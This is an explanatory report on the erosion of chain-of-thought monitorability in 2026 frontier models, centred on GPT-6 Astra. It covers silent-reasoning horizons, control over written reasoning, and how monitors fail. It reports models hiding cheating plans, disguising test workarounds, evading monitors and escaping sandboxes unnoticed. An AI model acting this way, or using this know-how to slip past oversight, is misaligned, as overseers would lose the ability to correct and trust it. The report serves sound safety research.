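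In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, described how oversight of AI systems was likely to erode. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's tests, some faster than AISI had expected.

### How long a task models can do without writing

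*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, is the broadest measurement of silent reasoning. Redwood Research ran the project jointly with three other research programmes. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in innocent text. Prompts and limits on output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

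The result is a time horizon, the time a person typically needs to answer a question that the model gets right half the time. The people had a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. Some benchmarks came with recorded human times, and the team ran small trials for others. For the rest, the team showed Claude Opus 4.7 real examples and asked it to estimate the times.

To find the horizon, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

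P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t))),

where t is the human time and a and b are constants for that model. The chance of success is one half when log t = a/b. Suppose a model solves 80% of the questions that take people one minute and 20% of those that take nine. The two rates lie equally far from 50%, so the horizon is halfway between one and nine on a logarithmic scale, which is three minutes.

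GPT-5.5's actual horizon is also roughly three minutes. Ward and colleagues find that the horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019. It takes seven such doublings to go from a second or two to three minutes.

Many of the human times are guesses by an AI model, so the team also measured difficulty without relying on people. It had OpenAI's o3-mini attempt each question eight times with written reasoning, and scored the question by the fewest reasoning tokens that led to a right answer. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon on this scale doubles every 437 days. The token scale agrees fairly well with the human-time scale.

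The pace is much less certain than the direction. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, so the horizon may be growing by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 a year. The interval for the token version is narrower, at 341 to 571 days, partly because it leaves out uncertainty in the token counts. The trend held when the researchers dropped any one model or kept only the questions with measured human times. In separate subject areas, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

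Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction, or to recognise that a situation is a test. It is probably too little for misbehaviour that takes a long plan, such as a model behaving well throughout training to keep its own aims, or colluding with other copies of itself. They measured only what models could do without writing out their reasoning, and some models write it out even when they don't need to. The figures are also a lower bound, because answering at once is unnatural for a model that has learned to reason first, and a model might hide some reasoning in text that looks harmless.

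The same data also support the view that text will survive. When models can write out their reasoning, the length of the software tasks they can complete has doubled about every 182 days, twice as fast as for silent reasoning. If both trends hold, silent reasoning's share of what models can do will fall by about half each year, though this is only a rough estimate because the two trends come from different kinds of task. The trends diverge after GPT-4, because most of the progress since then has come from reasoning that models write down. Written reasoning has therefore become more valuable to developers, which gives them more reason to keep it.

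Long chains of thought offer an overseer little reassurance. Models can now complete large software projects, but disabling a monitor takes no more planning than it did before. If a model can do that much planning without writing it down, the plan no longer has to appear in the text, even though the model still writes thousands of words about everything else.

### Why better prediction leads to silent reasoning

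Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each position, the model gives some probability to the token that really comes next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)).

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm, here 1.04, which is the quantity that pretraining reduces.

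In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published internal figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of choosing among 2.69 equally likely tokens to 2.14. Progress looks slow on this measure, which has a floor because some of the uncertainty in any text is irreducible. Nobody knows where the floor is, but Pachocki expects smaller and smaller gains to bring larger and larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it.

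Predicting text trains models to reason silently because people usually leave their working out of what they write. For example, a programmer might write a function, run it, and add a test that requires it to return 377 when its input is 14. A model in pretraining has to predict the 377 from the code above it in one forward pass, without making notes. As it gets better at predicting such tokens, it gets better at reasoning without a chain of thought. The example is relevant because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own code. Pachocki says one drawback of perplexity is that a chain of thought doesn't lower it, however much the reasoning adds to a model's abilities. For an overseer this is an advantage, because perplexity then tracks the part of a model's ability that doesn't depend on written reasoning.

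In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer draganover (2026) collected evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. Draganover concluded that better prediction makes models harder to monitor through their reasoning, and that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect. Draganover asked every frontier company to publish the relation between perplexity and performance without a chain of thought, as OpenAI had done the month before.

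Correlation is weak evidence here because almost everything about AI models has improved together. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this doubt about Pachocki's claim that lower perplexity led to the advance in mathematics. The doubt applies equally to silent reasoning. A period in which only one of the two quantities changed would be a better test.

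OpenAI's figures seem to offer a test of whether perplexity drives silent reasoning. As Zvi reads the chart, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. If perplexity is the driver, the silent reasoning of OpenAI's models should have improved little in those years and a great deal since. The Redwood study can't show whether it did, because it fits one steady rate of growth to all its models and the uncertainty is wide. AISI's results do fit a recent jump. According to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra silently solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most six for earlier models. But Astra's reported recurrent depth could also explain that jump.

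The flat stretch may be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model scores 1.00 on a passage that the old tokenizer splits into 250 tokens. If the new tokenizer splits it into 230 longer tokens, an equally good model will score 1.09, because each token covers more text. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, a real improvement over those years could look like no change. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data.

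Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the perplexity account is right, Microsoft's model should be about as good at silent reasoning as that OpenAI model, even if nobody at Microsoft intended that. A published no-CoT horizon for MAI-2 would help test this.

A model that can reason without writing out its steps may still write them out from habit if the company lets it write at length. But companies pay for every token, and Inc. Russia lists the wish to reduce computing costs among the causes of declining transparency, along with growing ability, architecture and training methods. A length penalty would teach a capable model to leave out the steps it doesn't need to write down. On a task where those steps are all an overseer wanted to see, the overseer would lose them, while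 the company would save money and notice nothing wrong with the answers.

### How monitorability changes during RL

Evidence about RL is less consistent. Several teams had noticed that chains of thought become easier to monitor early in RL, even though the reward doesn't depend on monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, published by a Harvard team in February 2026, examines when this happens. The team trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, for 800 steps on different kinds of problem, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. At intervals, it ran intervention tests like OpenAI's, with hints as the interventions and a larger model as the monitor.

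The table gives the change in the score (g-mean², as in OpenAI's evaluations), averaged over both models on science, coding and general questions.

| Training problems | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
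| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit came early, and in mathematics some of it was later lost. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this pattern because the early figure is the best result from the first 300 steps, which is partly luck, and the later figure is measured from that peak. Still, the team saw a quick rise followed by a plateau or slight decline in most of its individual tests.

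The benefit also depended on the data. Training Qwen3-4B on science problems made it slightly harder to monitor on science and much harder to monitor on code and in a test for sandbagging. Instruction-following problems, where an answer must meet stated requirements, helped most. Adding 600 steps of them to a run on the other three kinds of problem raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the small model's from 0.42 to 0.57, though part of these gains may come from longer training.

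These results count against the idea that RL inherently makes reasoning opaque. If it did, models should have become harder to monitor as they became more able, but the team found no consistent relation. For the smaller model, mathematical reasoning became easier to monitor as ability rose, while reasoning in other subjects often became harder to monitor. For Qwen3-4B, mathematical reasoning became harder to monitor as ability rose. OpenAI's December 2025 finding that two frontier RL runs did not materially harm monitorability also counts against the idea.

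The team attributes the early gains mainly to the models giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt. It did not find that answers came to depend more on the written reasoning, which makes the gains less reassuring. In the terms of the 2025 appeal, the models showed more propensity to reveal a hint, which further training can reverse, but no more necessity to reason in text.

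Training on very hard problems barely improved monitorability, and monitorability was consistently lower on harder test questions. This seems at odds with the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its thinking. One possible explanation is that a hint to a hard question spares the model reasoning it would otherwise have had to write out. Frontier companies need ever harder problems for RL because their models soon solve the easy ones, so the conditions that helped these small models may be disappearing at the frontier.

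### How rewards for answers reach the reasoning

Even if a developer leaves the chain of thought out of the reward, as OpenAI advised in 2025, rewarding the answer can change the reasoning. One way this can happen, identified in the 2025 appeal, is through the weights that answers and reasoning share. Another way would remain even if training could keep answers and reasoning separate.

Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats by copying the expected results from a test file. Its final message admits this 60% of the time when its reasoning states the plan, and 20% of the time when the reasoning leaves it out. A grader who sees only the final message gives 0 for an admission and 1 otherwise, so attempts that state the plan earn 0.4 on average and the others earn 0.8. RL strengthens every token of an attempt that does well, including the reasoning, so the model gradually stops stating the plan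 even though nobody graded its chain of thought.

On a problem too hard to solve silently, training instead strengthens the written steps, because right answers come mostly from attempts that wrote them out. Rewards for answers therefore tend to preserve the reasoning an answer needs and to put at risk remarks useful only to an overseer, such as a statement of intent. A developer could apply the penalty for a bad message only to that message's tokens, which would close the second route but leave the one through shared weights open.

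Developers have also graded reasoning without meaning to. In some of the RL behind recent OpenAI models, the language models that helped set the reward could see the chain of thought of the model being trained. Redwood Research calls this bad news in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that the exposure had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. The known accidents may have done little harm, but both companies put pressure on the reasoning without anyone choosing to. A modern training run has many graders and many kinds of task, and one wrong setting is enough to expose the reasoning to a grader.

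### Whether models can control what they write

To test CoT controllability, researchers give a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain subject or word. CoT-Control, a set of such tests from March 2026, found that controllability was low, which was good news for overseers. In one open model, it fell more than tenfold over the course of RL. The training that made reasoning models strong also seemed to make them less able to follow such instructions.

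OpenAI's study of 10 November 2026 had a less reassuring result. Its 15 authors include Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 appeal, who did the work while at OpenAI, and Pachocki, who also signed the appeal. OpenAI had a direct interest in the answer because it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments it uses to justify training and using a system. The researchers examined how each of four parts of a model's development affected no-CoT capability or CoT controllability, using models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

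| Part of development | Finding | Why developers do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought | Better prediction makes models more capable at nearly everything |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought | More computation per token can save memory or tokens |
| RL | Can raise controllability | It improves results on tasks that a program can check |
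| Model-generated data | Can raise controllability | Models write worked examples faster and more cheaply than people do |

The case that readability will fade unnoticed rests mainly on the last column. A developer could do any of these things without wanting to hide anything from overseers, yet OpenAI expects that together they will make models harder to monitor.

The finding about model-generated data is the least familiar of the four. Companies now train models partly on solutions and transcripts that earlier models wrote. One plausible explanation for the effect of this data is that it contains reasoning written in a requested style, while human writing offers few examples of people controlling their private thoughts on request. A model that imitates such reasoning may learn to treat its own reasoning as text it can adjust to follow instructions.

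### Reconciling the March and November results

Longer reasoning could explain much of the measured fall in controllability during RL, and so partly reconcile it with reports of a rise. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of obeying an instruction through any 100 tokens of reasoning. Over 1,000 tokens, it obeys throughout 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). If RL lengthens the reasoning to 10,000 tokens, the figure drops below 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). Measured controllability falls about fifteenfold, even though the model is just as good at following the instruction through any 100 tokens. AISI's tests fit this explanation. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggle to keep doing so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

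However, length can't explain the later rise, at least in OpenAI's own comparisons. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, when chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

The tasks used in RL probably matter too. Training on mathematics rewards any reasoning that reaches the right number, so an instruction about the reasoning is only a distraction. Commercial models also practise tasks that reward following the user's instructions, and they may learn to apply this skill to their reasoning as well as their answers. If so, the instruction-following data that made the Harvard team's models easier to monitor could also make a model better at editing its thoughts. A developer that measured only how easily a model can be monitored, or only how well it can edit its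 thoughts, would then miss the other effect.

The two findings also compare different things. A fall within one run shows what RL did to one model, while the models from GPT-5 to Astra also differ in pretraining, data and architecture. RL could lower controllability within a run while the next generation starts from a higher level. But OpenAI reports that RL itself can raise controllability, so these differences don't fully resolve the conflict. RL could still lower controllability in other runs, and its effect probably depends on how the developer trains.

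### Why the proxies are not monitorability

No-CoT capability and controllability both describe what a model could do. To escape a monitor that reads its reasoning, a model would also have to try, know roughly what the monitor was looking for, and do the harmful task well enough while hiding it. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring. OpenAI's researchers stress that being able to alter a chain of thought does not prove deception. AISI similarly qualifies its finding, since it explicitly instructed models to leave things out and has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

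Information theory gives another reason for caution. In February 2026, much of the team that later proposed training for monitorability showed that monitoring can work only if the reasoning has some mutual information, as described earlier, with the output (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*). Even then, a monitor may fail to extract the information in the text, which the team calls the information gap, or may make poor use of what it extracts.

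A model with a long silent horizon might still put everything in its written reasoning, in which case the proxy would exaggerate the danger. The danger would be missed if a model with a short horizon and little control wrote thoughts that were honest but too strange for the monitor to follow. Better monitors could also make up for less informative text, as long as the information is still there. So a doubling of the silent horizon doesn't mean that half of monitorability has been lost, and neither proxy shows how fast it declines.

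More direct tests have begun to appear, and they also show some decline. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, as Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This result measures success against a monitor, so it is stronger evidence than either proxy. But it comes from models that researchers were testing, so it is weak evidence about everyday use.

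AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to cover actions, outputs and other evidence as well as reasoning. If overseers could catch every dangerous act by looking at commands and file changes, losing readable reasoning would matter much less. AISI tested this by letting models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions.

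In the simulated sandbox with the weakest protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of rounds, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all rounds. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The newest model tested, which AISI calls only DERWENT, reached 32% by the same measure. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

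These results make readable reasoning more valuable. A simple escape involves few suspicious actions, so an overseer would most want to read the reasoning behind it. But a model might also be able to plan a simple escape without writing its reasoning down, within its silent horizon of three minutes. A complicated escape needs more planning and gives monitors of both actions and reasoning more to find. For now, the greatest risk from fading readability is therefore short, simple misbehaviour, and it will extend to longer plans only as far as the silent horizon grows.

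### Which of the changes happen without a decision

The claim that nobody will decide to drop readable reasoning is more convincing for model-generated data and the mix of RL tasks than for recurrent depth. Engineers choose recurrent depth before training, and a company can decline it. The data and task mix involve thousands of smaller choices, most of them made for reasons unrelated to oversight. A developer could still filter the data, check what each grader can access, and measure controllability at every stage. Anwar and colleagues report that training for informative reasoning made the written reasoning more consistent with the output in all their settings. But it did not undo the increase in controllability caused by a length penalty, and someone would have to choose to pay for the training.

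Before the evidence was published in November 2026, a developer could add model-generated data with no reason to think that it affected oversight. OpenAI now knows that such data can affect oversight, so if it changes nothing, it is knowingly accepting the loss.

Pretraining is the threat to readability that developers have the fewest ways to avoid. As it improves a model's general ability, it also improves the model's ability to reason without writing out the steps, and no one has shown how to get one without the other. Later training might get a model to write out more reasoning than it needs, but only as a habit. To keep the model dependent on written reasoning, a company would have to settle for a weaker base model, which would expose it to the full competitive pressure that readable reasoning was supposed to withstand.

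## GPT-6 Astra and its reported use of recurrent depth

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the closest thing to a test of the three views. If competition is ending readable reasoning, a leading company would adopt an architecture that needs less text, and its rivals would follow. If text survives because it is useful, a company that has found such an architecture would still keep its best model dependent on written reasoning. If readability is declining without anyone deciding to give it up, monitorability would fall even when the architecture hardly changes. Astra gives some support to each view, but how much depends on details that OpenAI has not published.

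### The leak and the reply

On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which runs the same layers more than once for each token, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. The source said the technique had improved Astra's performance but would make it, and models like it, harder to monitor. The Information added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, and that people at OpenAI and elsewhere worried more about what would happen if developers took the technique further. The same day, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI promised in a blog post to deploy the new model with additional monitoring of its chain of thought.

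Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. He took the article to describe a limited amount of recurrence, but mainly feared that OpenAI would go on to build a model that reasons almost entirely in its internal vectors. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, was extremely concerned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Daniel Kokotajlo first responded with a string of expletives. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

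These critics had in mind an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Redwood helped investigate, and Greenblatt wrote that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, made a similar point to Kahn.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, but called the technique fragile and said it was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

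The reply calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, now said it was great news that the increase in depth was small, and urged companies not to go further. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but asked him to work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. A researcher who posts as xuan had thought from the start that the alarm was excessive, because a few loops have much the same effect as a few more layers.

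People on both sides of this dispute had recently agreed. Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo, among others. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the paper asked developers to evaluate and report exactly what Pachocki's critics were asking about. The Information noted that the 2025 appeal had also cited research on a technique similar to the one in Astra.

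### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI released Astra with a system card on 3 September. The table separates what the company has stated from claims that still depend on the leak.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model | OpenAI's own tests |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| Astra does not reason in neuralese | Statements by OpenAI researchers |
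| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information's source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| Recurrent depth improved Astra's performance | The Information's source |
| Recurrent depth had little effect on monitorability | Statements by OpenAI staff |

OpenAI has come close to confirming the leak about recurrent depth. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues complained that The Information had caused undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of looped layers to keep Astra's reasoning legible. That complaint makes little sense unless Astra has some looped layers. But when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post, and the system card's short section on training doesn't mention loops. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* was treating the change of architecture as established.

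Press coverage didn't always distinguish recurrent depth from neuralese. Chivers (2026) explained neuralese in a short article about Astra, *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*. Nothing in the leak or in OpenAI's statements suggests that Astra uses neuralese, which would mean carrying its reasoning from token to token in vectors instead of text.

Outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, so they can't convert Pachocki's factor of two into a number of layers. The comparison also leaves out the models between GPT-4 and Astra. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, GPT-5.6 Sol had 80 and Astra had the equivalent of 200, Pachocki's statement would be true, but Astra would be two and a half times as deep as the model before it. And if Astra's loops share storage in the key-value cache, as described earlier, opaque computation could accumulate over many tokens even if each forward pass were shallow. Pachocki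 didn't say whether his measure would count this accumulated computation.

Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the worst interpretations of the leak. GPT-4 could do so little in one pass that its successors needed written reasoning to handle hard problems, so a model that needed little written reasoning would probably have to be many times deeper than GPT-4. If Pachocki is right, OpenAI found a technique that reduces the need for written reasoning but used it only a little, which is roughly what we would expect if written reasoning is worth using.

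### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI listed the decline among the most important things to know about the launch. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details and covers the intervention, process and outcome tests described earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both models, with access to different parts of their work.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
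| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap comes from how little Astra writes. Its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's, more often empty or nearly so, and more likely to omit information the monitor needs. Writing less can lower the score even if reasoning of the same length is equally informative in both models. Suppose a monitor catches 40% of misbehaviour when the reasoning is short and 80% when it is long, for either model. If Sol writes short reasoning 20% of the time, the monitor catches 72% of its misbehaviour (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%). If Astra does so 60% of the time, the monitor catches 56%.

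On some tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. On two, it remained even when the chains were long. In one of these, adding a patient's opinion to a health question changed the pattern of Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion. On another test, with coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly, Astra scored worse than Sol when both models' chains of thought were short. This was mostly because of the monitor's criteria, but Astra also tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more open about getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

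Some of the gains in the scores from actions and outputs are real. On the patient-opinion test and one other, Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. OpenAI found that other gains came from flaws in the tests or from mistakes the monitor made about Sol.

OpenAI also told both models to avoid detection and found that Astra evaded detection better than Sol, mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

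Controllability changed more. On chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The instructions included avoiding certain words and using only lower-case letters. The rise held across all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. When told to alternate capital and small letters on a physics problem, Astra did so throughout and got the right answer, while GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to comply and did not do so. In another example, OpenAI told the models not to think about the question at all, and Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk before correctly naming the person the question asked for.

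Six months earlier, OpenAI's models had almost no such control. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports scores of 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores are for chains of thought 10,000 characters long, or about 2,500 tokens at the usual four characters per token, so they aren't directly comparable with the newer ones. Across more than 13 models from various companies, scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

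### What the UK AI Security Institute found

AISI tested Astra before its release and reported its results in OpenAI's system card. On competition mathematics, it put the model's no-CoT time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other words, Astra solved about half of the problems that take a person half an hour, without writing any reasoning. (AISI's results from December, mentioned earlier, put the figure at about 40 minutes.)

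AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate. Competition problems and their solutions circulate widely online, and a model trained on them can recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose Astra could solve 30% of the half-hour problems silently and had also memorised the answers to a random two-sevenths of them. Memorisation would then raise its score from 30% to 50% (2/7 + 5/7 × 30%), which is enough to give it a horizon of half an hour.

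In AISI's own test of controllability, Astra obeyed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, though control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning. AISI also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI staff could generally follow it, but it contained more unclear phrases, some of which would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reasoning may become less legible late in a long task.

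AISI did not have time to finish its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall. AISI's results concern what Astra could do, and OpenAI's comparison with Sol is better evidence that monitoring had become less effective.

### The dispute over the cause

If Astra is harder to monitor because of its loops, a developer can remove them. But if the cause is greater capability, every company will face the same problem as its models improve, even if it promises to keep using ordinary transformers.

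OpenAI's staff favour the second explanation. Tomek Korbak, then at the company, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. He had spent several weeks looking for the cause of Astra's greater controllability. He reported that controllability had risen during RL, unlike in earlier models, and that across several generations it correlated strongly with how capable models were without a chain of thought.

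Pachocki gave a fuller explanation in his essay *An Alien Mind*, writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" for three reasons. First, better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they now work in settings where their reasoning is mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train on from the text they don't.

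The last reason is the indirect pressure that the 2025 appeal warned about, which comes from how developers choose to train their models, not from intelligence. Korbak ruled out only direct pressure, so the two accounts are compatible, but Pachocki's allows training choices a larger role than the phrase "a jump in intelligence" suggests.

Critics agree that more capable models will be somewhat harder to monitor, but they think Astra's drop in monitorability is too large for capability to explain. Their best evidence is the silent horizon, which rose from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, or 3.1 doublings. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured across many subjects, one doubling every 373 days, that rise should take more than three years. Even at the fastest rate within their margin of error, one doubling every 167 days, it should take about 17 months, but OpenAI released both models in 2026. One critic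 guessed that Astra's general ability alone would have produced a horizon of five to nine minutes.

But AISI thinks the number that departs most from the trend may be inflated. It would also be hard to explain by extra depth. If Astra were twice as deep as Sol and the horizon grew in proportion to depth, Astra's horizon would be only 7.2 minutes. To reach 30.9 minutes, the horizon would have to grow with roughly the cube of depth. That is possible, since some problems become solvable only when a model can take a minimum number of steps in sequence. But loops reuse knowledge the model already has, and by the estimates described earlier, they help much less than new layers do.

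Controllability fits OpenAI's account better. The odds of obeying (the chance of obeying divided by the chance of not obeying) rose elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol and eightfold from Sol to Astra, so by this measure Astra continued a rise that had already begun. The architecture could still explain the rise if Sol had loops too, but the leak concerned only Astra. Korbak's finding that controllability rose during Astra's RL also fits OpenAI's account, since an architecture doesn't normally change in the middle of training.

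This doesn't rule out pressure on the reasoning. In OpenAI's March tests, RL had reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, so the training has probably changed since then. Critics point out that graders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally seen models' reasoning. Some suspect this exposure is why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did. If they are right, Astra's rise to a similar level may have a similar cause. Critics also suggest that models may have learned from the internet that AI companies read their reasoning.

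Astra's shorter chains of thought are consistent with nearly every explanation, since a deeper model needs fewer words and so does one with better pretraining. OpenAI's comparison at equal lengths can't distinguish between these two explanations, because it removes the difference in length that both would produce. Where Astra remains harder to monitor at equal length, as on the patient-opinion test, a change in what training led the model to write is a more natural explanation than extra depth.

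In November, OpenAI accepted part of the critics' case in a study that Pachocki co-authored. The study covered models up to Astra and found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This is consistent with his statement in September, since architecture can contribute to a decline that would have happened anyway, so the dispute is now about how much architecture contributed.

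### What would settle it

OpenAI could probably answer much of the question. A developer can run a looped model with fewer loops than usual and measure its silent horizon again. A fairer test would be to train two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, because a model trained with loops may do badly when some are removed.

If OpenAI trained a version of Astra without loops and it reached 20 minutes, most of the rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would be due to something other than loops, because the rise from 3.6 to 20 is about 80% of the full rise on a logarithmic scale. If that version reached only 7 minutes, loops would account for about 70% of the rise on the same scale. The test problems would have to be new, for instance from competitions held after Astra's training ended, or contamination could distort both results.

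Explaining the rise in controllability requires different evidence. OpenAI could test saved copies of Astra from successive stages of RL to find when the rise began, then compare that with the dates when it introduced particular tasks or graders. It could also test the suspicion of accidental pressure by checking which graders could see the reasoning. Outsiders could do some of this work if they could run Astra without reasoning, but OpenAI has declined to offer that mode to the public.

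Another test would be a model as capable as Astra from a rival known to use an ordinary transformer. If its silent horizon was similar to Astra's, loops could not be essential. If its horizon was closer to Sol's, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the safety researchers best placed to press for such tests inside the company. All three had signed the 2025 appeal, and Understanding AI reports that they had been raising concerns about keeping models' reasoning legible. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account. The dismissals leave fewer people at OpenAI whose judgment on this question outsiders already know.

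### Cost, capability or competition

Accounts differ on what OpenAI gained from recurrent depth. The Information's source cited better performance. Kahn emphasises efficiency and notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. Hashim combines the two, explaining that the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

These gains partly overlap, because a developer can use a more efficient design either to charge less or to offer a more capable model at the old price. But loops don't automatically save computing power. If a model runs half of its layers twice, each token takes 1.5 times as much computation. A task that used to need 10,000 tokens then takes less computation only if the model can finish it in fewer than about 6,700. At 5,000 tokens, the total falls by a quarter. OpenAI's tests show that Astra writes less than Sol, but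 so would a model with better pretraining, and no published figure shows how much of the reduction comes from loops.

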